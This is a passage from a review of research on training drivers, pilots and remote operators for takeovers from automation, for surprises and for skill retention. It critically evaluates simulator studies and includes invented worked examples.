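Having taken over before makes a clearer difference. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about 1 second faster on their second takeover than on their first, in the experiments that compared the two. This is a large effect, since the average takeover time across all the experiments was 2.7 seconds.

Skill does not account for all of the one-second improvement. By the second takeover, the driver knows what the warning sounds like, how the simulator's brakes feel and perhaps what the obstacle will be, and also expects another warning. In a separate comparison, people who could anticipate the warning, for instance because it came at regular intervals, responded about half a second faster than those who could not. Most of these experiments last an hour or two, while a car owner may go months between takeovers and will have stopped expecting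 one.

Nearly all of the pooled experiments used simulators, but *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies on real roads in which drivers also responded faster after several rides. The cars only appeared to be automated, because a hidden person was driving. The same paper cites a study in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal level after a takeover. Repetition may therefore speed up a driver's first action long before it speeds up other parts of the takeover, such as the return of attention to the road.

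People took 1.35 seconds longer on average to respond when experiments gave them more time before the car reached its limit. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers who have time check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A training course could change either ability or motivation, and researchers cannot tell which from response times alone.

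### Hazard training in a partly automated car

*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles through Hazard Perception* (2024) describes the experiment closest to the original claim, which trained 32 novices with less than a year's driving experience. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and decide when to take over. One group of eight learned about the limits of the automation from videos. A second had hazard perception training, apparently a version of RAPT, a program in which trainees click on places that could hide a danger. A third group had both courses, and a baseline group learned only how to operate the system.

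Each novice then made four simulated drives. Every drive contained one hazard that the car would not avoid by itself, with clues beforehand that something was about to happen. The researchers counted how often drivers took over before the hazard appeared. They also recorded each driver's smallest time gap, which is

time gap = distance to the vehicle in front / own speed

so a driver who is 30 metres behind a van at 15 metres per second has a gap of 2 seconds. Neither measure is a takeover time. The car did not ask for help, and someone who takes over before the hazard appears has nothing to react to yet.

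Drivers who had taken both courses made the most early takeovers, significantly more than the baseline group. They also kept longer gaps than the baseline group, both in drives where a single clue revealed the hazard and in drives where they had to combine several clues. Drivers who had learned only about the system's limits kept longer gaps than the baseline group in the single-clue drives, but they did not make more early takeovers.

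The group with hazard training alone did worse than expected, making fewer early takeovers than drivers who had received neither course. Neither group had learned about the car's limits, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that the hazard-trained drivers saw the hazards but trusted the car to deal with them. The researchers point out that the hazard course was designed for ordinary driving, so it may have suited the task badly. The result could also be due to chance, because each group had only 32 opportunities for an early takeover, and one or two unusually passive drivers could have had a large effect. The published p-value is below 0.0001, but statistical methods for repeated measurements can overstate certainty when a group has only eight people.

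The paper concludes that hazard training has a pivotal role alongside teaching on system limits. The combined course beat the baseline and hazard training alone, but the paper reports no significant advantage over teaching on limits alone for either early takeovers or time gaps, so its results don't show that hazard training adds anything. An added benefit is still plausible, because a driver has to predict the hazard and also realise that the car won't handle it, but testing for it would require a much larger trial.

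### What practice added to teaching

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, measured how quickly novice drivers took over at Level 3 automation, where the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. They assigned 48 novices to three groups of 16. The baseline group learned how to use the system. The second group also had lessons on the system's limits, the effects of distraction, and the driver's responsibilities, including legal liability after a crash. The third group had the same lessons as the second and then practised.

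Drivers practised a three-step takeover four times in the simulator. They first left the other task and scanned the key areas of the road. They then switched off the automation by steering, braking or pressing a button. Finally, they watched how the traffic developed and chose a manoeuvre. After each attempt, they learned how fast and accurate they had been.

In the test, drivers did mental arithmetic at their own pace or a memory task at a pace set by the computer. A voice then told them to take over because of roadworks or fog 6 or 10 seconds ahead. In the table comparing the groups, "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

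| Measure | Lessons compared with baseline | Lessons and practice compared with baseline | Added by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | Sooner | Sooner | No clear difference |
| Switching off the automation | 0.85 s sooner | 0.82 s sooner | No clear difference |
| Area scanned during the self-paced task | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Area scanned during the computer-paced task | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
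| Average distance from the lane's centre | No clear difference | 11 cm less | No clear difference |
| Workload reported, out of 20 | No clear difference | 2.4 points lower | 1.6 points lower |

The lessons saved most of a second, in which a car at the road's 120 km/h limit would travel about 28 metres. Practice added no measurable benefit. Drivers who had practised were 0.03 seconds slower than those who had only taken the lessons, and the published figures imply that practice could have made drivers roughly 0.4 seconds faster or slower. One possible reason is that every participant had already experienced one takeover request in a practice drive before the training began. If most of the benefit of repetition comes from the first takeover, four more would not have added much.

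Practice seems to have had other effects, though less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Drivers scanned more widely only when they could pause their other task. The researchers measured this scanning before the takeover request, so it shows how drivers supervised the car rather than how they searched the road during the takeover. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the published differences between the three groups are inconsistent with each other. Drivers who practised steered closer to the lane's centre than the baseline group, but not clearly closer than those who had only lessons. Lower workload is the best-supported benefit of practice, since drivers who practised reported less of it than both other groups.

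Trained drivers may have reacted faster mainly because they were already watching the road, rather than because they understood the scene faster. Before any takeover request, drivers who had taken the lessons spent 11 percentage points more of their time looking at the road ahead than the baseline group, and those who had also practised spent 13 points more. Drivers who had practised also completed fewer sums. The trained drivers therefore knew more about the road when the takeover began. This is a safety benefit, but it requires drivers to give up some of the freedom that Level 3 automation is supposed to offer. If trained drivers had been as absorbed in the arithmetic as untrained drivers, they might not have reacted any faster.

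None of the groups received hazard perception training, so the experiment can't show whether that skill shortens takeovers. It does show that takeover time can fall without such training. Lessons about legal liability give a driver a reason to watch the road and respond promptly, even though they don't teach where a pedestrian may be hidden.

A 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez supports this finding. It compared lessons about the driver's responsibility with lessons that focused on the system's limitations. Wang and colleagues report that drivers who learned about responsibility took over sooner. Lessons on limitations also made people, especially new users, less interested in using the automation. Wang and colleagues' lessons covered both subjects, so their results can't show which one made drivers faster, but DeGuzman and Donmez's results suggest that responsibility mattered more.

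All of Wang's tests took place straight after the training. A reminder about liability may have its greatest effect in the first hour, and the experiment does not show how the drivers would have behaved a month later. The experimenter also knew which training each person had received, which could have influenced the sessions.

To test the original claim properly, researchers could give half of a group of novices hazard training and the other half an equally long course on something else, such as the car's controls. Everyone would then do the same absorbing task until an alert came 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, as in the experiment by Wright and colleagues. Hazard training would have shortened the time to situation awareness if, with a 4-second warning, the trained drivers noticed more hazards than the other group, and the gap between them and trained drivers who had been steering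 all along was smaller than the same gap for the other group. Recording takeover time would also show whether the trained drivers acted sooner.

### Checking before taking control

Some training teaches drivers to make checks before they take over. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) introduced a routine called CHAT (check, assess and takeover). They borrowed the idea of a short checklist from aviation. Their training uses an animated presentation to explain what the driver is responsible for at each level of automation, and an expert talks through the routine as a car approaches a takeover. They compared this training with an operating manual, which is roughly what the buyer of a new car gets.

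A simulator study published by the RAC Foundation measured how often drivers checked their mirrors after being told to prepare to drive, and whether they noticed a car following too closely. This is a better test of readiness than takeover time, because a driver who brakes for roadworks without having seen the car behind may still cause a crash. In the foreword, the Foundation's Steve Gooding says that drivers who understand their role and have a simple checklist are "best placed to resume routine control". The word "routine" is important because an emergency, unlike a planned handover, may not leave time for a checklist.

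Experts' behavior in a real car resembles the first two steps of CHAT. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors, who train new examiners, into real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself. The assessors described their thoughts during the drive. When a takeover request came, they wanted to assess the surroundings immediately and to know what had caused the request. They were allowed to look away from the road but generally kept watching it.

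The assessors' behaviour is a useful model for training, but it doesn't prove that experts take over faster. The study had no novices to compare them with, and thinking aloud probably made the traffic harder for them to ignore. They also sat in the back and took over by pressing two buttons, while the hidden driver continued to control the car.

A good checking routine can make takeover time longer. Suppose two drivers on a motorway each get a warning from their car that their lane closes in 10 seconds, while another car is overtaking in the next lane. The first driver takes the wheel after 2 seconds, starts to move across, and notices the other car only when it honks at 4 seconds. The second driver checks the mirrors and sees the other car after 2.5 seconds, takes control after 4.5, lets the car pass, and changes lane after 7. The second driver's takeover time is more than twice as long,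 but their time to situation awareness of the overtaking car is 1.5 seconds shorter.

Zhang and colleagues likewise cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered too hard. They also point out that published mean takeover times are flawed because they leave out drivers who never respond and so have no takeover time.

This flaw could make a successful course look harmful. In this invented example, 100 drivers receive a takeover request before any training. Ninety respond after an average of 3 seconds, and the other ten do not respond at all. After training, the 90 are no faster, but the other ten now respond after an average of 8 seconds, in time to avoid a collision. The mean takeover time rises from 3 seconds to

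(90 × 3 + 10 × 8) / 100 = 3.5 seconds

even though nobody got slower and ten people who would have crashed did not. A report on the course should therefore give the share of drivers who responded in time alongside the mean.

Checking first does not always slow a takeover. In Wang's experiment, too, some drivers practised scanning before switching off the automation, but they took about as long as those who had only had lessons. They may have saved time on the later steps, or the feedback on their response times may have encouraged them to hurry the scan. The experiment did not record whether they finished scanning before taking control.

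Whether a driver has time for the extra seconds of checking depends on the car and the situation. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, notes that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control, which is enough for a careful driver on the motorway. If a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the same checking routine could use up all the time available. A driver with only 3 seconds usually needs to brake at once and look around while slowing down. Training in these checks should therefore include some takeovers that leave no time for the full routine, so that drivers practise shortening it.

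## Situation awareness training in aviation and other work

Hazard perception courses teach drivers about particular dangers, such as a pedestrian hidden by a van. Courses for airline crews, aircraft mechanics and control room operators more often teach situation awareness as a general skill, in the hope that people who learn to notice, understand and think ahead will do so in any situation. That would be very useful to remote operators, who can't know in advance which street they will see next.

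### What the courses teach

The European Commission funded ESSAI, a project in which airlines and research institutes spent three years designing and testing a course for airline crews. The course renames Endsley's three levels "notice", "understand" and "think ahead" (Hoermann, Soll and colleagues, 2003, *Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration in training*).

The table lists the usual parts of such courses, with examples mostly from ESSAI. The levels are approximate. For instance, comparing two instruments can reveal a misread number as well as a misunderstanding.

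| Part of the course | What trainees practise | Main level |
|---|---|---|
| Managing attention | Dividing the flying and the thinking so that neither pilot has too much to do | Perception |
| Checking understanding | Comparing two sources and looking for facts that don't fit | Comprehension |
| Projecting ahead | Picturing a later stage of the flight and choosing signs that would confirm it | Projection |
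| Planning for contingencies | Agreeing before the descent what to do if the first approach fails | Projection |
| Sharing information | Saying decisions aloud and holding meetings between shifts | All three |

ESSAI also taught pilots to recognise signs that they or a colleague were losing awareness, such as fixation on one task or unresolved confusion. This could be valuable because earlier studies of drivers found that people often have little sense of what they have missed.

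Sharing information matters most when several people work on the same thing at different times. A mechanic who starts work on a half-repaired aircraft has to know which parts the previous shift removed and why. Endsley and Robertson (2000) studied this kind of work at a major airline in *Situation awareness in aircraft maintenance teams*. Robertson and colleagues describe a maintenance course built on five concepts: shared mental models (a common understanding of the job), saying decisions aloud, shift meetings and teamwork, giving feedback, and individual situation awareness. They based the content on an analysis of what the teams needed. This makes the course more likely to be relevant, but showing that it works would require a comparison with teams who did not take it.

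### Sixteen airline crews

The ESSAI course began with a DVD and a game on a classroom floor. One pilot talked the other through a grid of squares, where obstacles used up time and imaginary fuel, while an extra task kept their hands busy. The crew then flew two training flights in a full simulator and discussed the video recordings with the trainers.

In one training flight from Basle to Lyon, low air pressure required the crew to raise their minimum flight level to clear the mountains. Lightning then closed Lyon airport, and on the way to Geneva a controller offered them a descent below the safe altitude. These events required no unusual flying skill, but a crew that did not think ahead could get into trouble.

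*ESSAI*, a 2003 conference paper by Hörmann, Soll and other members of the same team, reports the evaluation. Thirty-two airline pilots flew in crews of two. Eight crews took the course, the other eight flew an ordinary training session, and all 16 flew a test scenario before and after. Observers rated the crews' awareness at set events during each scenario.

After the course, most ESSAI crews had moved from "understand" to "think ahead", while the control crews stayed at "understand". To find out how much of a change is due to a course, researchers can calculate

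effect of course = (trained after − trained before) − (control after − control before).

The course's effect is the trained crews' improvement minus the control crews', so if trained crews improve by 0.5 points and control crews by 0.3, the effect is 0.2 points. This effect was significant for the total awareness score. Among the five parts of the flight that the researchers scored separately, it was significant only for the briefing before descent. The effect on handling distractions from the cabin was close to significant (p of about 0.06). Both groups got better at managing threats such as bad weather and high ground, but the difference between them was not significant.

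Some of the benefit may have come from extra practice. The final report's summary describes the simulator sessions as otherwise identical, but its description of the procedure lists two training flights for ESSAI crews and one for control crews. The DVD, floor game and debriefing took another two to three hours. An ordinary course with the same amount of simulator time might have worked as well.

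The ratings are also open to bias. The observers were the instructor who ran the simulator and the psychologist in charge of the experiment, who presumably knew which crews had taken the course. Their rating scale used the words "notice", "understand" and "think ahead", which the course had just taught. When the weather at the destination was close to the legal minimum, a crew got the top mark for discussing what they would do if the approach failed. Two pilots who each thought of the same plan but didn't mention it would have scored lower. Saying the plan aloud is good practice, but it doesn't necessarily show that a crew understood the situation better.

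Hoermann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study proves the training effective and that the training minimises the loss of situation awareness. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that crews discussed future problems more fully in their briefings, at least in the next day's test. The researchers point out that the study was small, with a 30 to 50% chance of missing a real difference, and that the crews were already so good that they had little room to improve.

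Small groups are common in this field because crews and full simulators are expensive. *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* compared three untrained crews, seven that learned a strategy, and four that learned it and had a special display. With only three untrained crews, one unusually good crew could change the result, so the researchers also looked for relationships between behaviour and safety across all 14 crews. But such a relationship could appear even if the strategy did not help, because good crews might both follow it and fly safely.

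ESSAI's ratings also do not show how quickly anyone understood a situation. Better briefings may well save time later, since a crew that has already discussed a failed approach has less to work out when it happens. A remote assistant usually has no such briefing and first sees the scene when the request arrives, so they have to do any thinking ahead while the vehicle waits.

### Questions during a simulated fault

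In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues gave all groups the same amount of training time, about three and a quarter hours. The 40 participants, all technical students, learned to run a simulated spacecraft life support system. They had to keep oxygen, pressure and three other quantities within limits, and find the cause when something failed. The training covered five faults.

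One group drilled the correct steps, practising each fault five times. A second group practised each fault three times, switching their focus between keeping the system stable and finding the cause. This method, called emphasis shift training, is meant to teach people to manage their attention. The third group had both emphasis shift training and situation awareness training. During later exercises, the instructor stopped the simulation and asked, for example, what was happening to the temperature, what that meant and what to do next. The students then discussed their answers. The second group spent about 35 minutes on an unrelated talk and film to match the time the third group spent on the extra training.

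The researchers tested awareness two and six weeks later by stopping the simulation and asking similar questions, a method based on SAGAT. This method should have favoured the students who had practised with such questions, but the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The training was also brief, with about seven stops.

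The next table shows the percentage of time that quantities were outside their limits, averaged over tests given immediately, two weeks and six weeks after training. Lower numbers are better.

| Training | Practised faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Emphasis shift | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| Emphasis shift and situation awareness | 10.8% | 10.1% |

Burkolter and colleagues found that the effect of training depended significantly on whether the fault was new. They describe the awareness group as better with new faults, but it was only about 1 percentage point ahead of the drilled group on these and about 3 points behind on practised faults. Students who had emphasis shift training alone had the best averages on both kinds of fault, although the overall differences between groups were not significant.

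The results for finding the cause of a fault are more encouraging. Drill worked better for practised faults, while the combined training helped more with new ones. This pattern was significant for speed, but for accuracy only at a lenient 10% threshold. The speed result is useful because someone who finds the cause sooner has probably understood the situation sooner. But the clear difference was between the combined training and drill, so learning to shift attention may have produced the benefit without the awareness questions.

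### Training the mind in general

In *Situational awareness ability and cognitive skills training in a complex real-world task*, O'Brien and O'Hare (2007) asked whether training could help people with less natural aptitude for situation awareness. They measured aptitude with the WOMBAT, a computer test in which people manage several tasks at once. Aero Innovation, which makes the test and so has an interest in the results, summarises the experiments in its *Bibliography of WOMBAT Articles*.

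In the first experiment, 28 students learned to use an air traffic control simulation, then received training in either cognitive management or procedures. The type of training predicted their later performance (p = 0.05). Students with low WOMBAT scores did worst after procedural training, but low scorers who had cognitive management training did better. This suggests that cognitive management training may help the people who need it most. However, the result is fragile, because a p-value of 0.05 in such a small group is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. The experiment also measured performance in the simulation, which can improve without better situation awareness.

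A still more general approach is to train working memory. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, had 20 people practise dual n-back for two weeks, a memory task in which people follow two streams of items at once and say when an item matches one from several steps earlier. Their SAGAT scores in a flight simulator and their own ratings of how well they understood the situation rose significantly, while the scores of 18 people who did a different task did not.

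A significant improvement in one group but not the other doesn't by itself show that the groups improved by different amounts, because the second group might have improved almost as much and narrowly missed significance. SAGAT also relies on memory, so the training could have raised people's scores without helping them understand a scene they can still see.

### Whether a course can replace experience

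Telling people to think ahead helps only if they know enough to work out what could happen. A new remote operator might ask what a parked van will do next but not recognise its reversing light. *A Training-Centered Approach to the Situational Control Model* points out that research gives little guidance on which skills lead to situation awareness.

The ESSAI pilots were already experienced, with an average of 6,306 flying hours, so the trial cannot show that a course replaces experience. When ESSAI researchers asked pilots what training could improve, the pilots rated managing workload and recognising a loss of awareness as highly trainable, and experience as hardly trainable. Burkolter's students were beginners, and the awareness questions did not raise their awareness scores. Perhaps such questions help only people who know enough to answer them, but the two courses differed in too many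 other ways to tell.

Other courses teach knowledge of the job directly. In a study of 66 pilots, *Weatherwise* evaluated a computer course on recognising and responding to signs of worsening weather. Pilots' own reports suggested that they were more likely to use these signs afterwards. *Training General Aviation Pilots for Convective Weather Situations* describes a study in which 91 pilots took either a two-hour course on how and when to use weather displays or a control activity. Weather training would not help a pilot diagnose an engine fault, but it can cover specifics that general advice to pay attention leaves out, such as which clouds are dangerous.

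A course can replace some experience if someone has already worked out which cues matter, as with the signs of infection that researchers taught to nurses of premature babies. It can also supply rare cases much faster than the job does. If one request in 500 involves a hidden pedestrian, 40 video clips give an operator as many examples as 20,000 requests at work. But the clips leave out the other 499 requests, so trainees may not learn how rare the danger is or how to stay alert when nothing happens. They also see only the kinds of danger that the course's designers thought of. General habits are therefore more likely to help alongside varied cases than in place of them.

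### How a test can flatter a course

A course can look very effective if the test reuses its material, as RAPT's built-in test did. In an invented example, one group of operators studies ten street scenes with a trainer, while another spends the same time answering ordinary requests. Before training, both groups correctly predict what will happen in 40% of scenes.

| Group | Before | After, on the course's scenes | After, on new scenes |
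|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Ordinary requests | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A company that tested only the trained operators, and only on the course's scenes, could report an improvement of 50 percentage points. On new scenes, the course raised scores by 5 points more than ordinary work did. Most of the 50 points came from remembering the ten answers, and another 10 came from practice the operators could have had without the course.

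ESSAI avoided this mistake in its simulator test by using a different flight, but another of its tests was closer to the lessons. Pilots analysed an incident before and after training, and those who had taken the course added more causes and preventive measures related to situation awareness and threat management. They had just spent hours learning those concepts, so the result shows that they remembered them and could apply them on paper, but not that they would notice the same problems in flight.

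Self-ratings can overstate or understate the gain from training. Trainees who enjoyed a course and know its purpose may report better awareness without having gained any, while those who have learned about hidden pedestrians may lower their ratings because they now realise how much they used to miss. In ESSAI, the trained pilots came to rate their own handling of threats higher than the control pilots rated theirs. The observers, however, saw both groups improve and found no significant difference between their gains.

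An employer who wants to know whether a course makes remote operators faster could test them on unfamiliar streets a month later and compare them with colleagues who spent the same time on ordinary practice. The assessors should not know who took the course. They should record how long each operator needs to predict correctly what will happen and how quickly they answer the vehicle's request.

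## Training for events nobody expects

Even when operators are tested on unfamiliar streets, they know that something is about to happen because they are taking a test. Emergency drills teach them how to respond, but also when to expect the emergency, and at work they usually get no warning.

Suppose a company trains its remote operators to handle a frozen camera, when the picture stops but the robot keeps moving. Every Friday afternoon, a trainer freezes the picture and the operator has to stop the robot. In this invented example, a new operator takes 12 seconds at first and 4 seconds after a month of drills. Then the picture freezes on a Tuesday during an ordinary delivery, and the same operator takes 10 seconds to stop the robot, which covers about 14 metres in that time at walking pace. Six of the 8 seconds saved in the drills depended on knowing that the freeze was coming.

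Another Friday test could not have revealed this, because the operator would again have known what to do and when. To separate knowing what to do from knowing when to do it, a trainer has to present the practised event without warning. Changing how the event looks also tests whether the operator can recognise it.

### Pilots outside the drill

Airline pilots train for a few emergencies, including the aerodynamic stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, in which the crew pulled back on the controls during an unexpected stall and overrode the automatic system designed to prevent it.

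In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. All 18 responded correctly when these events came as they do in training. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same events came in unfamiliar circumstances, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They also took longer to respond to surprising events.

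The pilots knew the correct responses, so they had trouble recognising when to use them or carrying them out while surprised. But the unfamiliar versions changed both the circumstances and the pilots' expectations, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) also point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

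Landman and colleagues compared how pilots handled the same stall with and without a warning. Twenty airline pilots learned a stall recovery procedure and practised it in a simulator. Each then faced the stall twice. One time, they had been warned that it would happen at a certain landmark. The other time, they believed they were starting an unrelated experiment on illusions of movement when a strong tailwind took 75 knots off their airspeed within five seconds. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

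The researchers checked whether pilots followed four parts of the procedure, such as starting the recovery by pushing the nose down. Pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it earlier in the same session. But the researchers had also asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt just as that stall began, so the difference reflects distraction as well as surprise. A remote operator may face both if one robot fails while the operator is looking at another.

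Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, while startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. The stall mainly caused surprise. Startle can cause delays too. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, stronger startle responses were associated with slower reactions to a secondary listening task. A frozen picture makes no noise, so it may surprise an operator without startling them.

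### Varied practice before a new emergency

Landman's team tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type most of them did not know well. Each pilot spent about half an hour flying 14 practice runs in which either an engine or the rudder failed. The researchers assigned most of the pilots at random to two groups of ten, then moved three of the more experienced ones into the group with predictable training to balance the two.

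Pilots in the predictable group finished all the runs with one type of failure before moving to the next type, and they knew what would fail. The varied group switched types every two runs and, at the start of each pair, knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures also came at different moments, in different winds and sometimes in poor visibility.

The test took place at a different airport. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Pilots had practised with each failure separately but never with both together, nor had they practised landing with a weak engine. When one engine is weak, the stronger one pushes the aircraft to one side. Below about 80 knots, the controls cannot counteract this push at full power, so a pilot has to land faster than usual or use less power.

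| Result in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average power in the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 20.5 s | 22.0 s |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 24.1 s | 10.9 s |
| Pilots' own rating of how easy the events were to understand, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

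The difference in landings is very large. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 27 to 87 percentage points, but even a 27-point gain would be useful. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they began to lose control, which made the sideways push worse. The varied group seems to have better understood how speed and power affected control.

Varied practice improved how pilots handled a new problem, and perhaps how well they understood it, but did not measurably speed up how fast they identified it. The two groups took about equally long to name the engine failure. The varied group appeared to name the rudder failure 13 seconds sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant and was based on the 12 pilots who named it correctly, only five of whom were in the varied group.

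The experiment also cannot show which part of the varied practice helped. The pilots who received it had less warning, more kinds of conditions and a different order of runs. They also had to speed up partway through some runs, which may have taught them directly that speed restores control. The test came soon after practice, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasts.

The researchers included another surprise, unrelated to the practised failures, in which the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. The varied group named this problem after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136. The difference was not significant, and the published figures are compatible with varied practice making pilots anything from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. The pilots had apparently learned something about uneven engine power rather than how to handle surprises in general.

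### Why harder practice can teach more

During practice, the varied group took longer to identify failures, so an instructor who watched only the practice might have thought the predictable course was better. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, collected many cases in which the training that led to better performance during practice led to worse performance later.

In an experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three patterns of fast arm movement. One group finished practising each pattern before starting the next, while the other practised them in random order. The first group was faster throughout practice, but ten days later the random-order group was faster, whether the test mixed the patterns or grouped them. Its advantage was much smaller when they were grouped, so part of the benefit may come from practising in the same way as the test.

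Landauer and Bjork found something similar when people learned names. People who were tested on a name several times in a row got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. Those who recalled four or five other names between tests got about 43% right during practice and 41% later. The best schedule started with short gaps that grew longer, and people who followed it recalled 48% later.

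Schmidt and Bjork argue that repetition lets people reuse an answer they already have in mind, while mixed practice makes them retrieve it each time. An operator who has just dealt with four frozen cameras will expect a fifth and doesn't need to work out what has gone wrong. If the next failure could be a flat battery or a blocked wheel, the operator has to diagnose it, as the job will require.

Varying one task can help in a different way, by showing people how its parts are related. Catalano and Kleiner had people press a button when a moving object reached a certain point. People who practised at four speeds made larger errors (52 milliseconds) than those who practised at one (38 milliseconds). But at speeds outside the practised range, the four-speed group was more accurate.

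How people feel about their practice is a poor guide to how much they are learning. Schmidt and Bjork cite a study of keyboard training in which trainees preferred the schedules from which they learned least. In *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease*, Bjork later described how trainers wrongly assume that whatever improves performance during training is best and that training must match the later task in every detail.

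Feedback can also come too often. In one experiment, people who learned the result of each arm movement straight away were more accurate during practice than people who saw a graph of their results after every 15 attempts. Two days later, without feedback, the second group was more accurate. This qualifies the earlier point about quick feedback, but people can feel how their own arm moved, whereas a remote assistant may have no way to learn the outcome without feedback.

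### When variety does not help

Schmidt and Bjork note that the advantage of mixed practice reverses when people get very little practice, and those who repeat one task at a time remember it better. This is probably because a beginner has to learn what the response is before practising how to choose it. A new operator who is still looking for the stop button can hold little else in mind, so they may learn almost nothing about any failure if every run presents a different one. Landman's pilots did well after only half an hour of practice, but they already had thousands of flying hours.

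Added difficulty helps only if it exercises something the person will need later. In one experiment that Schmidt and Bjork cite, extra tasks between attempts made people perform worse both during practice and afterwards. Making an operator find the faulty reading exercises a skill they will need, but playing loud music during the drill probably would not help, unless the control room is noisy.

Ordinary drill is still useful for an event that always looks the same and needs the same response. Casner's pilots handled the familiar emergencies perfectly, but a company goes wrong if it takes this as evidence that the pilots would recognise the same emergencies in other forms.

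### Which skills fade first

People also forget emergency skills between the rare occasions when they need them. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled results from 53 papers on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, an average performer would drop to about the 8th percentile of scores at the end of training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. The average covers very different tasks, though, so it cannot predict how much a particular operator will forget.

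*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) describes an older experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done and recognising that something was abnormal.

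Casner and three colleagues then asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots mostly steered well by hand, but in one condition they missed 12 of 32 speed targets during the busy minutes after an abandoned landing.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune a radio beacon without the computer that normally handles navigation, so they had not forgotten how to work the older equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

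The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed something wrong with a slow altimeter, but five did not check it against the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When every airspeed display failed, 15 pilots flew close to a stall, and half of the 16 triggered the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings at their airline did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

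Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they began using automation, so some of their weaknesses may not be due to forgetting. They had also practised some skills more than others. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to fly by hand, but none kept practising navigation with radio beacons. The older experiment is better evidence that cognitive skills fade faster, because it tested the same pilots before and after the break.

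Flying with automation may help preserve cognitive skills if pilots keep following what the automation is doing. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose thoughts more often drifted away from the flight made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The correlation could also arise because less able pilots let their minds wander more.

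A remote driver returning after several months away will probably relearn joystick steering quickly. Their memory of the order of a recovery procedure, or their ability to work out which of two readings is false, is more likely to have faded. A short test drive on a clear pavement would mostly check steering, which needs checking least.

### Six versions of one failure

A course on the frozen camera could teach operators the more general principle that a picture may be out of date and should be compared with something else. The invented examples below differ in their signs, timing and correct response.

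| Version | What the operator sees | When it happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clock on the picture stops, but the speed display shows movement | Two minutes into a delivery | Stop |
| 2 | A pedestrian stands strangely still and the clock has stopped | While the robot waits at a kerb | Stay there until the picture returns |
| 3 | The picture moves, but three seconds behind the controls | The delay builds up over a minute | Stop until the delay clears |
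| 4 | The front picture freezes, but the side cameras work | Halfway across a quiet road | Finish crossing slowly with the side cameras |
| 5 | The front picture shows an empty street, but cars are passing in the rear one | At the takeover, before the robot moves | Do not set off; report the front camera |
| 6 (false alarm) | Nothing moves, but the clock is running | On an empty street at night | Carry on |
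| Test | The picture and clock are normal, but the speed display stays at zero while paving slabs slide past | On a ramp, when the robot should be parked | Apply the brake |

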